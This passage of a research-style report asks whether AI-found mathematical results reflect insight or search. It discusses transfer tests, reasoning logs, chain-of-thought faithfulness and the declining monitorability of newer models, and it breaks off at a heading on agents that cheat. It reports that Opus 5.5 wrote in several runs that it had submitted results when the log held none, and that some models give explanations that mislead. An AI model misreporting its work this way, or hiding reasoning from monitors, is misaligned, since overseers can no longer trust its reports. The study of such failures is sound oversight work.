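Some psychologists have argued that insight is nothing more than an efficient search. Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that all creative thought consists of *blind variation and selective retention*, which means producing ideas without knowing in advance which will work, then keeping the ones that do. Simon, who also helped to found AI research, described problem solving as *heuristic search*, in which rules of thumb guide the solver towards promising steps. Their views combine into one argument:

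1. Before testing a new idea, nobody knows whether it will work.
2. People and machines do favour some ideas over others, but the knowledge behind these preferences came from earlier trials, by themselves, their teachers or their ancestors.
3. A test then separates the ideas that work from those that don't.
4. Seeing a problem differently is also a choice among candidates, which in this case are descriptions of the problem instead of steps towards a solution.
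5. Nothing else happens when someone has an insight.
6. Therefore insight is efficient search.

Critics mostly attack the claims that reformulation is a kind of search and that nothing else is involved.

**Reformulating the search space.** Kaplan and Simon argue that solvers search for better descriptions of a problem as well as for solutions. This is their answer to the critic, who concludes that a solver who finds the colour argument must have left the search space, because trying domino arrangements can never produce it. A useful rule of thumb when looking for a better description is to notice what stays the same across failed attempts. On the chessboard, the two squares left over at the end always have the same colour. Their experiment supports this view. Some people received a blank board, and others received one with the words "bread" and "butter" on the squares in place of the two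 colours. The people with labelled boards solved the puzzle faster, because the labels drew their attention to the pairing.

The critic can answer that the experimenters supplied the labels. People also supplied the better formulation that lowered the bound in the uncertainty inequality. But Claude chose its own search space when it traced the ECDSA seeds, so machines can also set up the problem.

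**Transformational creativity.** In *The Creative Mind* (1990), Margaret Boden distinguished exploring a space of ideas from changing the rules that define it. For example, geometers who dropped Euclid's parallel postulate could think about spaces that Euclid's rules excluded. Geraint Wiggins replied in 2006 that changing the rules is also exploration, in a larger space of sets of rules.

Wiggins's reply saves the argument but can make it untestable. If the space contains every possible set of rules, it also contains every idea anyone could have, and no discovery could count as evidence against the theory. "Insight is search" is informative only when someone states how many candidates the solver considered and what brought them to mind. If a mathematician considers five descriptions of a problem and one works, choosing among them supplies only about 2.3 bits of information. Campbell would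 say that earlier searches supplied the rest of the information. He may be right, but the mathematician didn't carry out those searches while working on this problem.

A search can find something that works without revealing why it works. In *Epistemic Gaps and the Attribution of (AI) Discovery*, Duede and Friedman discuss a rule for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible when each item must be packed before the next is known. A language model proposed programs, an evaluator counted the bins they used, and after about a million rounds the system had a rule that beat the two standard ones. Duede and Friedman argue that the system discovered the rule, even though it lacked general mathematical competence and awareness of its own abilities. In their view, discovery requires revealing or closing a gap in knowledge, but it doesn't require understanding.

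That seems a reasonable use of "discovery", but it leaves open whether there was any insight. The evaluator counted bins, so it didn't reward explanations. People can still read the program and describe its strategy, which is to pack items tightly but avoid leaving gaps too small to use. That description might help someone with a different packing problem, even if the program's exact formula doesn't.

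A defender of the search view can reply that a system could also search for explanations, given a suitable score. This is true, but the most obvious score for an explanation is how much it helps with other problems. The argument is therefore a good reason to think that search can produce insights, but it doesn't make the word "insight" redundant, because two searches that use the same amount of compute can produce ideas that differ greatly in usefulness.

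### Measuring what an idea saves

Suppose a solver spends an average of *C*₀ dollars per solved problem without an idea and *C*₁ dollars with it. The idea reduces the cost by a factor of *C*₀/*C*₁. If this factor is clearly above 1 on problems that were not used to find the idea, the idea counts as an insight for that solver and those problems. The colour argument does not reduce the cost for someone who already knows it, so the factor must always be reported for a specific solver.

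A test could run as follows:

1. Write the idea down as a short text, and choose the test problems before anyone sees a result.
2. Use a fresh solver, which may be a person who hasn't met the idea or a model whose training ended before its publication.
3. Assign attempts at random to three conditions: no hint, an irrelevant hint of the same length, and the idea.
4. Give every attempt the same total budget, including the cost of reading the hint.
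5. Compare the success rates and the costs per success.

Hints need a control for length because even a meaningless procedure can exploit a short one. Timothy Gowers writes in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) that his group at Cambridge wants to measure a proof's difficulty by the shortest hint that would let an expert reconstruct it. But an expert could try every hint of *k* bits, so the group uses something like 2ᵏ + *t*, where *t* is the time needed to reconstruct the proof from the right hint. Gowers adds that surprising hints should count for more than their length. "Look for a counterexample" is one bit if the alternative is "look for a proof", but it should count for more when nearly everyone believes the conjecture.

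Using one hint on many problems makes the test more demanding. A hint that contains the answers to twenty problems has to be about twenty times as long as a hint that contains one answer, while a real idea can help with all twenty without being any longer.

Leaked answers in a hint can still be hard to spot. One check is to give the hint to a model too weak to do the mathematics itself. If the model gets an answer right, the hint probably contains that answer.

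The test also has to specify whether the solver knows that the hint is relevant. In experiments published from 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of people thought of this unaided, and about 30% did after reading a story about a general who splits his army to attack a fortress along several roads. The figure rose to about 75% when the experimenters told people that the story might help. Most people could therefore apply the story to the problem, but many did not notice that it was relevant until they were told.

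### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory wants to know whether an idea from an AI-generated proof is an insight. It chooses 40 unsolved problems and makes five attempts at each under every condition, with a budget of $20 per attempt. After the test, an auditor finds that the text describing the idea reveals the answers to ten of the problems.

| Hint | All 40 problems | The 10 leaked problems | The other 30 problems | Cost per success on those 30 |
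|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 200 (10%) | 5 of 50 | 15 of 150 (10%) | $200 |
| Irrelevant, same length | 24 of 200 (12%) | 6 of 50 | 18 of 150 (12%) | $167 |
| The idea | 72 of 200 (36%) | 42 of 50 | 30 of 150 (20%) | $100 |

With the idea, the success rate rises from 12% to 20% when the leaked problems are excluded, compared with 36% when they are included. At 20%, each success takes 40% fewer attempts on average than at 12%. If the idea made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear about 6% of the time, and the real uncertainty is greater because five attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. The laboratory should test more problems before it calls the idea an insight.

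If the saving is real, we can compare it with the cost of finding the idea. An idea that cost $5,000 to find and saves $67 per solved problem pays for itself after 75 problems.

### What transfer experiments have found

Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues tested transfer from a machine to people in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in its neural network's activity and kept those that were both teachable and new. A concept was teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on example positions, chose better moves in other positions that used the concept. It counted as new if it described AlphaZero's games better than human games.

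Four leading grandmasters then solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in similar positions, and solved new puzzles. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each phase had only about a dozen puzzles, so the smallest improvement was roughly one puzzle. The experiment also had no control group of grandmasters who practised on unrelated positions, so some of the gain may have come from getting used to puzzles of this kind. The results show that transfer from AlphaZero to experts is plausible, but four people are too few to measure its size.

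In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could transfer what it had learned about planets' orbits to the forces on them. They trained the model on orbits from about 10 million simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict the planets' positions very accurately. Newton's law of gravitation would produce the same predictions and also give the force on each planet, so they trained the model further on a small number of examples of these forces. A few examples should have been enough if the model had already learned Newtonian mechanics, but its predictions of the forces were poor. A program that searched for formulas to fit those predictions found strange laws that changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

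The model had learned something closer to a set of separate rules for predicting orbits. Kepler's laws similarly describe planetary orbits well but don't explain tides or falling apples, as Newton's laws do.

Later work suggests that the failure depended on the design of the model. In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Ziming Liu, Sophia Sanborn and colleagues made the model predict positions as continuous numbers and trained it with some noise. It then fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it formed internal representations of the Newtonian forces. This limit encodes the physical principle that the next state depends only on the present one, so the researchers supplied part of the insight.

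Improved scores can also be mistaken for transfer. Some AI systems for mathematics store lemmas or small programs in a library to use on later problems. Ian Berlot-Attwell, Frank Rudzicz and Xujie Si studied two of these systems, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, in *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024). The systems' developers had reported higher accuracy, but the systems almost never reused anything from their libraries. Further tests suggested that the gains came mainly from correcting errors and comparing several answers. A transfer experiment should therefore check that successful attempts use the idea being tested.

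### The unit distance counterexample

Erdős's construction for the unit distance problem starts with a square grid. A distance occurs often in the grid if its square is a sum of two squares in many ways. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², so a grid point can have up to 16 others at distance √65, counting all directions. The prime factors of 65, 5 and 13, both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying 65 by another such prime, 17, doubles the number of directions to 32, but the longer distance needs a larger grid. Erdős got slightly more than *n* unit distances from *n* points this way, and believed nobody could do much better.

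Mathematicians can describe the grid as a set of complex numbers and replace it with a more general number system, called a number field. The natural approach is to pick one field and take ever larger sets of points from it. Will Sawin, a co-author of the *Remarks*, shows that this gives essentially the same bound for every suitable field, so there is no sign that the choice of field matters. OpenAI's model instead kept the primes and the size of the region fixed and let the degree of the field grow. A fixed prime can then split into more and more factors, each of which offers another choice of direction.

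Alon and colleagues calculate that a simplified version gives at least *n*^(1+δ) unit distances, with δ about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. *n* would need more than 10³⁶ digits for *n*^δ to reach 2. A system that scored small sets of points by counting their unit distances could never have detected this advantage, so any search the model did was among ideas rather than sets of points.

Mathematicians disagree about how deep the idea was. Thomas Bloom says a person would have needed enough time for the problem, a serious wish to disprove the conjecture, faith in generalising the grid, and knowledge of class field theory, the branch of number theory that supplies the fields. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to find a counterexample with number fields of bounded degree. He had thought of increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Gowers guesses that an expert would have needed only a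 short sequence of hints, much shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof about the number of distinct distances between points. Melanie Matchett Wood believes the right group of experts would have found a counterexample if someone had asked them to look for one.

The idea transferred to the sum-product conjecture, but not to the nearest problems. Sawin examined the distinct distances problem and the unit distance problem in three dimensions, and found serious obstacles in both. The sum-product conjecture concerns how many different sums and products can be formed from two members of a set of numbers. The numbers from 1 to 10 give 19 sums and 42 products, while the first ten powers of two, starting from 1, give 55 sums and 19 products. Erdős conjectured, roughly, that at least one of the two counts must always be nearly as large as possible. Quanta Magazine reports that four mathematicians,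 including Bloom, used related techniques to find sets of real numbers for which both counts grow more slowly than expected. The conjecture for integers remains open.

This is good evidence that the idea is useful, but nobody ran a control. The four mathematicians also knew that a famous Erdős conjecture had just been disproved, which may have encouraged them to look for counterexamples to other conjectures.

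The model supplied the construction and a valid proof, but people supplied much of what Thurston would have valued, including a shorter proof, an explanation of why experts had missed the route, and an analysis of where the method stops working. Sawin noticed that one prime is enough, where the model had used many. Wood points out that the model's paper failed to cite closely related work, so part of the understanding was already in the literature. Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the result improves our understanding of discrete geometry. The result shows that number theory has more to offer the field than people suspected, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools.

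### Erdős problem 1196

A set of whole numbers is *primitive* if none of them divides another. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi asked in 1966 how large the sum of 1/(*n* log *n*) over such a set can be if all its members are large. They conjectured that its limit is at most 1. The best proven bound was about 1.399 when, in April 2026, Liam Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro and received a proof. Price has no formal training in mathematics, as Castelvecchi (2026) notes in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*

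*Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) explains the method as a random walk. At each step, the walk divides the current number *n* by a prime power *q* that divides it, until it reaches 1. If *q* is a power of the prime *p*, the probability of choosing it is log *p*/log *n*. From 12, the probability is about 28% each for going to 6 or 3, and about 44% for going to 4. Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can meet a primitive set at most once. The probabilities of meeting the set's members therefore sum to at most 1. With suitable starting points, the probability of meeting a large number *n* is close to 1/(*n* log *n*), which gives the bound.

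Earlier proofs had used a similar walk without describing it as one. They always removed the largest prime factor, which lost a constant factor. In his post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (What's new, 2026), Tao calls the new choice of probabilities the key innovation and credits it to the AI-assisted proofs, although those proofs did not use this notation or framework.

Of the three cases, this one has the clearest evidence of transfer. The method settled three other open conjectures and gave shorter proofs of two known theorems. Przemek Chojecki used similar methods with GPT-5.4 to answer another Erdős problem, number 858. Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky carried some of the results over to polynomials and permutations. However, Alexeev and colleagues could not apply the method to a related question about real numbers that are only approximately primitive, because these seem to lack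 the divisibility structure that the walk needs.

Still, a list of solved problems doesn't show how much easier the idea made them to solve. GPT-5.4 Pro also solved one of the three conjectures, problem 1217, in an autonomous run, and might have done so even if nobody had solved 1196. Researchers could run a controlled test by giving problems 858 and 1217 to a model whose training ended before April 2026. In some attempts, the prompt would include a description of the new walk. In others, it would include a description of the old one, which would make a good control because it has the same length and subject.

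Alexeev and colleagues disclose who contributed what. GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proof for 1196 by itself. For a new proof of an older theorem about primitive sets, people contributed the downward walk and suggested two lemmas, and the model assisted with the rest. People also repaired a defect in the new walk, which can skip every number with exactly two prime factors, as it does when it goes from 12 straight to 3. Several of the theorems need a version that doesn't skip them.

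Mathematicians also differ on how impressive the original proof was. Jared Duker Lichtman, who had proved the 1.399 bound, compared it to a chess opening that people had overlooked because of "human aesthetics and convention". Daniel Litt told Castelvecchi that the result was "reasonably interesting".

### The Jacobian conjecture counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps given by polynomials, such as a rule that turns three complex numbers into three others. The Jacobian determinant of such a map measures how much it stretches space near each point. If the determinant is a nonzero constant, one can undo the map in a small region around any point. The conjecture was that one can then use another polynomial map to undo it everywhere.

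On 20 July 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample. The conjecture remains open in two dimensions.

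Anyone who can differentiate polynomials can check the map. Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, so it has no inverse.

The check doesn't show why such a map exists. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026), Tao points out that because the map has degree seven, its determinant could have had degree 18. About 1,300 coefficients had to vanish, but a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust, and three such polynomials have only 360. A blind search would therefore have been very unlikely to find the map.

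Mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation, and Tao wrote his own version of it. His version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. The cubic (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) comes from three such pairs, because any of its three factors can be the linear one. This is why three inputs can share an output. But if the product changes only slightly, its roots move only slightly, so one can still tell which root belonged to the linear factor and undo the multiplication locally, though not globally.

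Two obstacles remain. Doubling the linear factor and halving the quadratic one leaves the product unchanged, so Tao fixes their relative size. The domain also has too many dimensions, so he restricts the products to a three-dimensional slice. There are essentially three kinds of slice, which correspond to differential operators with three distinct roots, two equal roots or three equal roots. The domain is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space only when exactly two roots are equal.

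Tao can therefore say what happens when the slice changes, which is the kind of question that matters in Woodward's account. But he calls the success of that one slice a "miracle" for which he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, tried a more elementary approach. They used some simple properties to derive which combinations of variables appear in the map, but could not explain the coefficients.

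Max Weinreich doubts that the digestion shows any human understanding. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026), he describes it as a report of thoughts that Tao got from an AI. He compares people in this position to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The novice is sure to win one game or draw both, but has shown no skill. Tao reports a smaller role for the AI, saying that he used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. Even if the chatbot contributed more than that, anyone can test whether Tao or a reader now understands the map by asking them new questions about it, such as what changes with a different slice.

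Weinreich argues more broadly that people come to understand mathematics by working it out and writing it up themselves, so they gain less understanding from reading a finished explanation. Transfer experiments could also test this by comparing people who derived an idea with people who read it.

The evidence of transfer is weaker here than for problem 1196. Weinreich says dozens of follow-up papers appeared within a week, many of them written quickly with AI. We can't tell from the number of papers whether the counterexample made the problems in them easier or only made the subject popular. The geometric explanation is more likely to transfer than the published formula, so it matters who found the explanation first. Fable may have started from the same geometry and reported only the formula, or it may have found the formula in some other way. Settling this would require a record of how the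 model reached the formula.

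## What reasoning records reveal

A record of how Claude Fable reached its counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture could show whether it wrote down the geometry before the formula. Such records can contain several kinds of material, which are relevant to different explanations of a result.

| Part of the record | What it can support or count against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning, or *chain of thought* | Insight, if a new way of seeing the problem comes before the solution | Whether the text reflects what produced the answer |
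| Tool calls and their results | Retrieval, if the agent opened a page or file with the answer | What the model already knew from training |
| Discarded candidates and their scores | Search, through the number of candidates | Ideas the model dropped without testing them |
| Code history, meaning every saved version of a program or proof | Search, if many small edits raised the score; insight, if one change made the difference | Why the model made that change |

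A record of one attempt provides almost no evidence about sampling luck or selective reporting, since both depend on the other attempts. But it can reveal epistemic luck, for instance when two mistakes in a calculation cancel out.

### Reading the records of AI agents

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues in Jena and Delhi used such records to study whether AI agents reason scientifically. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), they ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains. In four of these, such as molecular simulation, the agent mainly had to carry out a known procedure. In three others it had to infer something hidden: a molecule's structure, the ions in a solution or the resistors in a circuit. In the eighth it had to plan how to synthesise a molecule. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each run in two simple harnesses.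 The newest, Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

Sonnet 4.5 also labelled the steps in a sample of the records as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgements, revisions or final commitments, and linked each step to the ones it drew on. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained evidence and then ignored it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. Only 26% showed the agent revising a belief after evidence had refuted it.

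In one run, an agent suspected that a molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated that ester's spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the real spectrum showed three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer in its next message.

The labels seem fairly reliable. On 25 records that people also labelled, the model agreed with them 95.7% of the time, while the people agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. But the labels cover only what the agent wrote, so an agent that used a result without mentioning it would count as having ignored it. The 68% is also a share of records, and a record counts even if the agent ignored only one result, which may do no harm. Ignored evidence was most common (82% of records) in the domains with known procedures, where agents did best, and less common (60%) in those with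 something hidden to find.

Reliability was poor in two of the hard domains, identifying molecules from spectra and identifying ions in solution. In both, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed (pass^k) fell below 0.05 by *k* = 4 to 6, as it would for a system that succeeds in about half its attempts.

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better harnesses cannot fix these habits. Of the variation in success that their statistical model accounted for, the choice of harness explained only 1.5%, while the models' reasoning ability explained 41.4%. Giving agents the first steps of an earlier successful run helped with known procedures, but in the hard domains agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run. However, both harnesses were minimal, and in Moalla and colleagues' work on Lean proofs, the same model performed very differently with two simple harnesses.

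### Newer models

Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) found a similar pattern in a small repeat with GPT-5.5, reported in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*. They asked the model which crystal structures a simulated material prefers and why, and labelled its steps in much the same way. In three runs with an ordinary planning harness, 83% of the steps were tests and none updated a belief.

They then gave GPT-5.5 a harness that keeps a register of hypotheses. Each hypothesis has a probability, which the model can change only by attaching evidence, and it counts as supported only at 0.8 or above. With this harness the model regularly updated its beliefs, so the missing updates may partly reflect what a model is required to write down. The model still chose the probabilities. It never overturned a hypothesis that had started above 0.7, either because those hypotheses were right or because its tests were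 too weak.

Later experiments judge agents by what they do and report instead of labelling every step. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) asked agents to measure how well a plate conducts and stores heat. The agents could design four heating experiments and fit a simulator to the results. In some tasks the simulator left out a real physical feature, such as a glued joint inside the plate. For each property, an agent had to give a range that it was 95% sure contained the true value.

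In those tasks, Sonnet 4.5's ranges contained the true value 39% of the time. The figure was 62% for Claude Opus 5.5, 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 99% for Claude Fable 5.2, all at default settings. Opus 5.5 reached 97% at its second-highest reasoning setting. The April results are therefore a poor guide to the best models of late 2026, at least on this kind of problem.

The agents' explanations were a poor guide to their accuracy. Opus's ranges contained the true value 77% of the time when it named the missing physics, while Astra's did so 82% of the time when it failed to name it. The reason is in the log of actions. Astra ran an experiment with gentle heating, which makes several of the missing effects negligible, in 70% of these runs, and Opus did so in 8%. Someone who graded only the written conclusions would have missed this difference.

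Models still sometimes accept hypotheses without testing them. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) has 52 tasks built from the records of real laboratories, in which an AI agent returns realistic readings for whatever experiment the tested model designs. Fable 5.2 had the highest average score, 45 out of 100. Wan and Zhu classified 16 runs in which Opus 5.5 scored zero, and in seven it had accepted a mechanism without testing it. In one task, a sugar measurement on oysters read about 30% too low. Opus checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out as the cause, but it never tested the one-microlitre transfer, which delivered only about 70% of the sample.

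### Does a sound result need a sound process?

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude from their April results that the knowledge such agents produce "cannot be justified by the process that generated it". A long-standing philosophical reply to this kind of argument draws on Hans Reichenbach's 1938 distinction between the context of discovery, which is how someone comes to an idea, and the context of justification, which is the reasons for accepting it. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accepted the structure because it explained which compounds benzene forms.

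The reply works for formal proof. If Lean accepts a proof and the formal statement is the intended one, the theorem is justified even if the model ignored evidence in every session. It also works for the ECDSA seeds, because anyone can rerun the generator and compare 160 bits.

It fails when the check is a single noisy experiment. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. A laboratory tests each once, in an experiment that detects a real effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is none. It gets 80 true positives and 45 false ones, so a positive result is right 64% of the time. If a less selective system proposes 1,000 hypotheses of which only 10 are true, the laboratory gets 8 true positives and about 50 false ones, and a positive result is right only 14% of the time. How far the same experiment justifies a hypothesis therefore depends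 on the process that produced the hypothesis.

More checking can make up for a careless process. Two more independent experiments, both positive, would raise the 14% to about 98%. For proofs, a single pass through a proof checker is enough, because its false-positive rate is practically zero.

A check can also test the wrong thing. In the heating tasks with missing physics, the Claude 5.5 models often reported wrong values for the material's properties, yet in every run a further measurement fell within the range they had predicted. Someone who checked only the predictions would have accepted the wrong values.

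A second objection to the April conclusion draws on Alvin Goldman's 1979 argument that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the process looks like textbook science. On the more closely guided simulation tasks, the best agents scored almost perfectly despite ignoring evidence, so by Goldman's standard their process does justify those results. The April conclusion is most convincing for the hard domains, where the agents often failed and only the agent's own work supported its answer.

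### Does written reasoning reflect what drove the answer?

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares a chain of thought to a person thinking out loud, which often, but not always, gives some insight into how the person reasons. Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it matches the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways it can be unfaithful, each needing its own test.

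| How the text misleads | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| The model settles on an answer first and then writes reasons for it | Add a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the text mentions the hint |
| The model needs the extra computation that writing allows, but the words don't describe it | Cut the text short or insert mistakes, and see whether the answer changes |
| The choice of words carries a hidden message | Paraphrase the text, and see whether performance drops |

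Another test is to ask a model a question and its reverse. The model may answer yes both to "Is river A longer than river B?" and to "Is river B longer than river A?", with a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments is then probably an excuse for saying yes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length are generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

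Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much a model's explanations help predict its answers. They gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. Other models then predicted the original model's answer to a slightly different case, with and without seeing the explanation. Seeing the explanation removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. Raising accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, would remove 30% of the errors. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they replaced the explanations, which were written for users, with chains of thought.

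Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men.

These were quick yes-or-no judgements, which a model can make without writing anything down. Research problems usually take longer chains of reasoning, where the text may be more informative. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) reports the finding in its title from tests of eleven models. The evidence comes mainly from one set of multiple-choice questions with simple hints added, a task very different from a proof that takes 15 hours.

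This protection is getting weaker. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers report that models that are better at predicting text can also do more reasoning without writing it down. They expect chains of thought to reveal less as models improve. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and says Astra can do many more tasks with no written reasoning. Astra also settled five of the Erdős conjectures in Adamczewski and Bloom's list.

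Even when the reasoning is faithful, the records are usually too long for people to review (*Research with AI Agents*, 2026). Claude's two sessions on the Riemann hypothesis produced 31 million tokens, which would take a person roughly 1,500 hours to read. In practice, another model has to do most of the reading, as Sonnet 4.5 did in the April study.

### Reasoning from a leaked premise

A chain of thought can look like a discovery even when its decisive premise came from somewhere else. This can happen even if every sentence is faithful and every step is valid, because a valid derivation has the same steps wherever its premise came from.

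In the circuit experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol's explanation began with the 28 pairs of qubits, which the starter file had given it. A model without the file could have noticed that 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 and written the same explanation word for word. A reader who didn't know about the file couldn't tell which had happened.

A premise learned in training is harder still to spot, because it isn't in any file the model was given. A line such as "let us try a random walk that divides by prime powers" may be a new idea or may come from a similar proof in the training data. False starts before the idea are weak evidence that the model worked it out, and a premise that appears in the first line without any argument is a reason to look for a source. To find out where the premise came from, someone has to search the prompt, files and training data for it, or run the system again without it.

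Changing the facts can also show whether an agent drew its conclusion from experiments or from memory of the published study. Wan and Zhu altered the hidden truth in some of their simulated laboratories but left the documents given to the agent unchanged. In eight of the ten cases that allowed a verdict, the agent's conclusion matched the new truth, so it had come from the experiments.

### What logs can establish

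A harness can automatically log several useful facts, which is safer than asking the model because the log doesn't depend on the model describing its own reasoning faithfully. In the heating experiments, 33 runs of Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting ended without a submission. In 16 of these, Opus wrote that it had submitted its results, but the log contained no submission.

A harness can count the candidates an agent tries by recording every program, proof or experiment it sends to the verifier. This count is a minimum, because the model may have rejected other ideas without submitting them, and one program may test millions of possibilities. Still, if the log contains only three candidates, the agent did not run a large search through the verifier during that attempt.

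If the agent can reach the internet only through the harness, the log will list every page it read. Yao and colleagues used this kind of record to show that most solutions found with live web access came from attempts that had opened a published solution. If the log lists no pages, the agent did not retrieve the solution from the web during the attempt, but it may still have recalled it from training.

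**When the decisive idea appeared.** The first written mention of an idea gives the latest date it could have arisen, because the model may have used it earlier without writing it down. For the invariant subspace problem, if the idea of coupling the blocks appears in Claude's records before 5 November, when Claude read OpenAI's construction, the idea cannot have come from that construction.

Logs also help people check a finished paper. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) points out that someone who reads only the paper can't tell whether an AI system made up the experiments in it. Luo and colleagues tested AI scientist systems for faults such as selecting results after the fact. An AI auditor that saw only the final paper correctly judged whether a project had a fault 51% of the time, hardly better than chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time.

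Some mismatches between claims and the work behind them show up only when someone checks each claim. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check of the team's own research system, XCIENTIST, and three others. Between 3.6% and 16.7% of XCIENTIST's accepted claims did not match the sources, code or experiments cited for them, depending on the task and the kind of comparison. The other systems did worse in every comparison.

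For the Jacobian counterexample, the most useful part of the record would be the order of events. If Fable multiplied a linear polynomial by a quadratic one before it had the formula, it probably started from something like the geometry that Tao later described. If it first tried many families of polynomials and the geometry never appears in the record, search is the better explanation, although Fable could have used the geometry without writing it down.

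## What each explanation implies for oversight

People who oversee AI research at companies, journals or government agencies usually have to act before anyone knows for certain how a system found its result. They can start with the most likely explanation and ask what it predicts.

| Likely explanation | What to expect next | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Search | More results wherever checking is cheap, including some that exploit flaws in the check | The verifier |
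| Luck | Mostly failures at the same budget | Fresh attempts at the same problem |
| Selective reporting | A lower success rate than the announcement suggests | The number of problems, attempts and analyses |
| Retrieval | Weaker results on questions with little published research | The closest earlier work, and what the system could read |
| Insight | Sudden progress on related problems, including by other people and models | Whether the idea helps with those problems |

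### Search and faulty checks

A search keeps whatever the verifier accepts, so it finds the verifier's mistakes as well as correct answers. Moalla and colleagues ran h1, their simple harness for Lean proofs, on 236 statements from a public collection of conjectures, all selected as open, and it settled eight. It also produced short disproofs of several statements that people had translated into Lean incorrectly, including a faulty translation of the Poincaré conjecture.

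According to the Poincaré conjecture, a three-dimensional space that is finite in extent and has no edge is a three-dimensional sphere, apart from stretching and bending, if every loop in it can shrink to a point. Grigori Perelman proved this in 2002 and 2003. The Lean version lacked a hypothesis, and omitting one can easily make a true statement false. Without the condition on loops, for instance, a three-dimensional torus is a counterexample, because a loop around it cannot shrink to a point.

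h1's disproof was valid, and Lean was right to accept it. The mistake was in the translation, which Lean cannot check. A disproof of the Poincaré conjecture is obviously suspicious because mathematicians know that the conjecture is true. If the conjecture had been open, the same disproof might have looked like a discovery. A surprisingly short solution to a famous problem is therefore a reason to reread the formal statement first. Repeating the run would not help, because every new attempt may exploit the same mistake. The collection's maintainers have since fixed most of the faulty statements, so a search system can also be a good way to test a verifier before people rely on it.

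A verifier with an excellent record on easy problems can be unreliable on hard ones, because correct candidates are rarer. Suppose it wrongly accepts one bad candidate in 10,000. If one candidate in ten is right, 99.9% of the accepted answers will be right. If only one candidate in 100,000 is right, about 91% of the accepted answers will be wrong.

Checks in the natural sciences are slower and less exact. Bisht and colleagues give the example of new battery materials. A quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only an indirect measure of whether a material is stable. Trying to make the material can take months, and people still have to interpret the outcome. A search that relies on the calculation will tend to select materials whose stability the calculation overestimates.

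### Agents that cheat on research tasks

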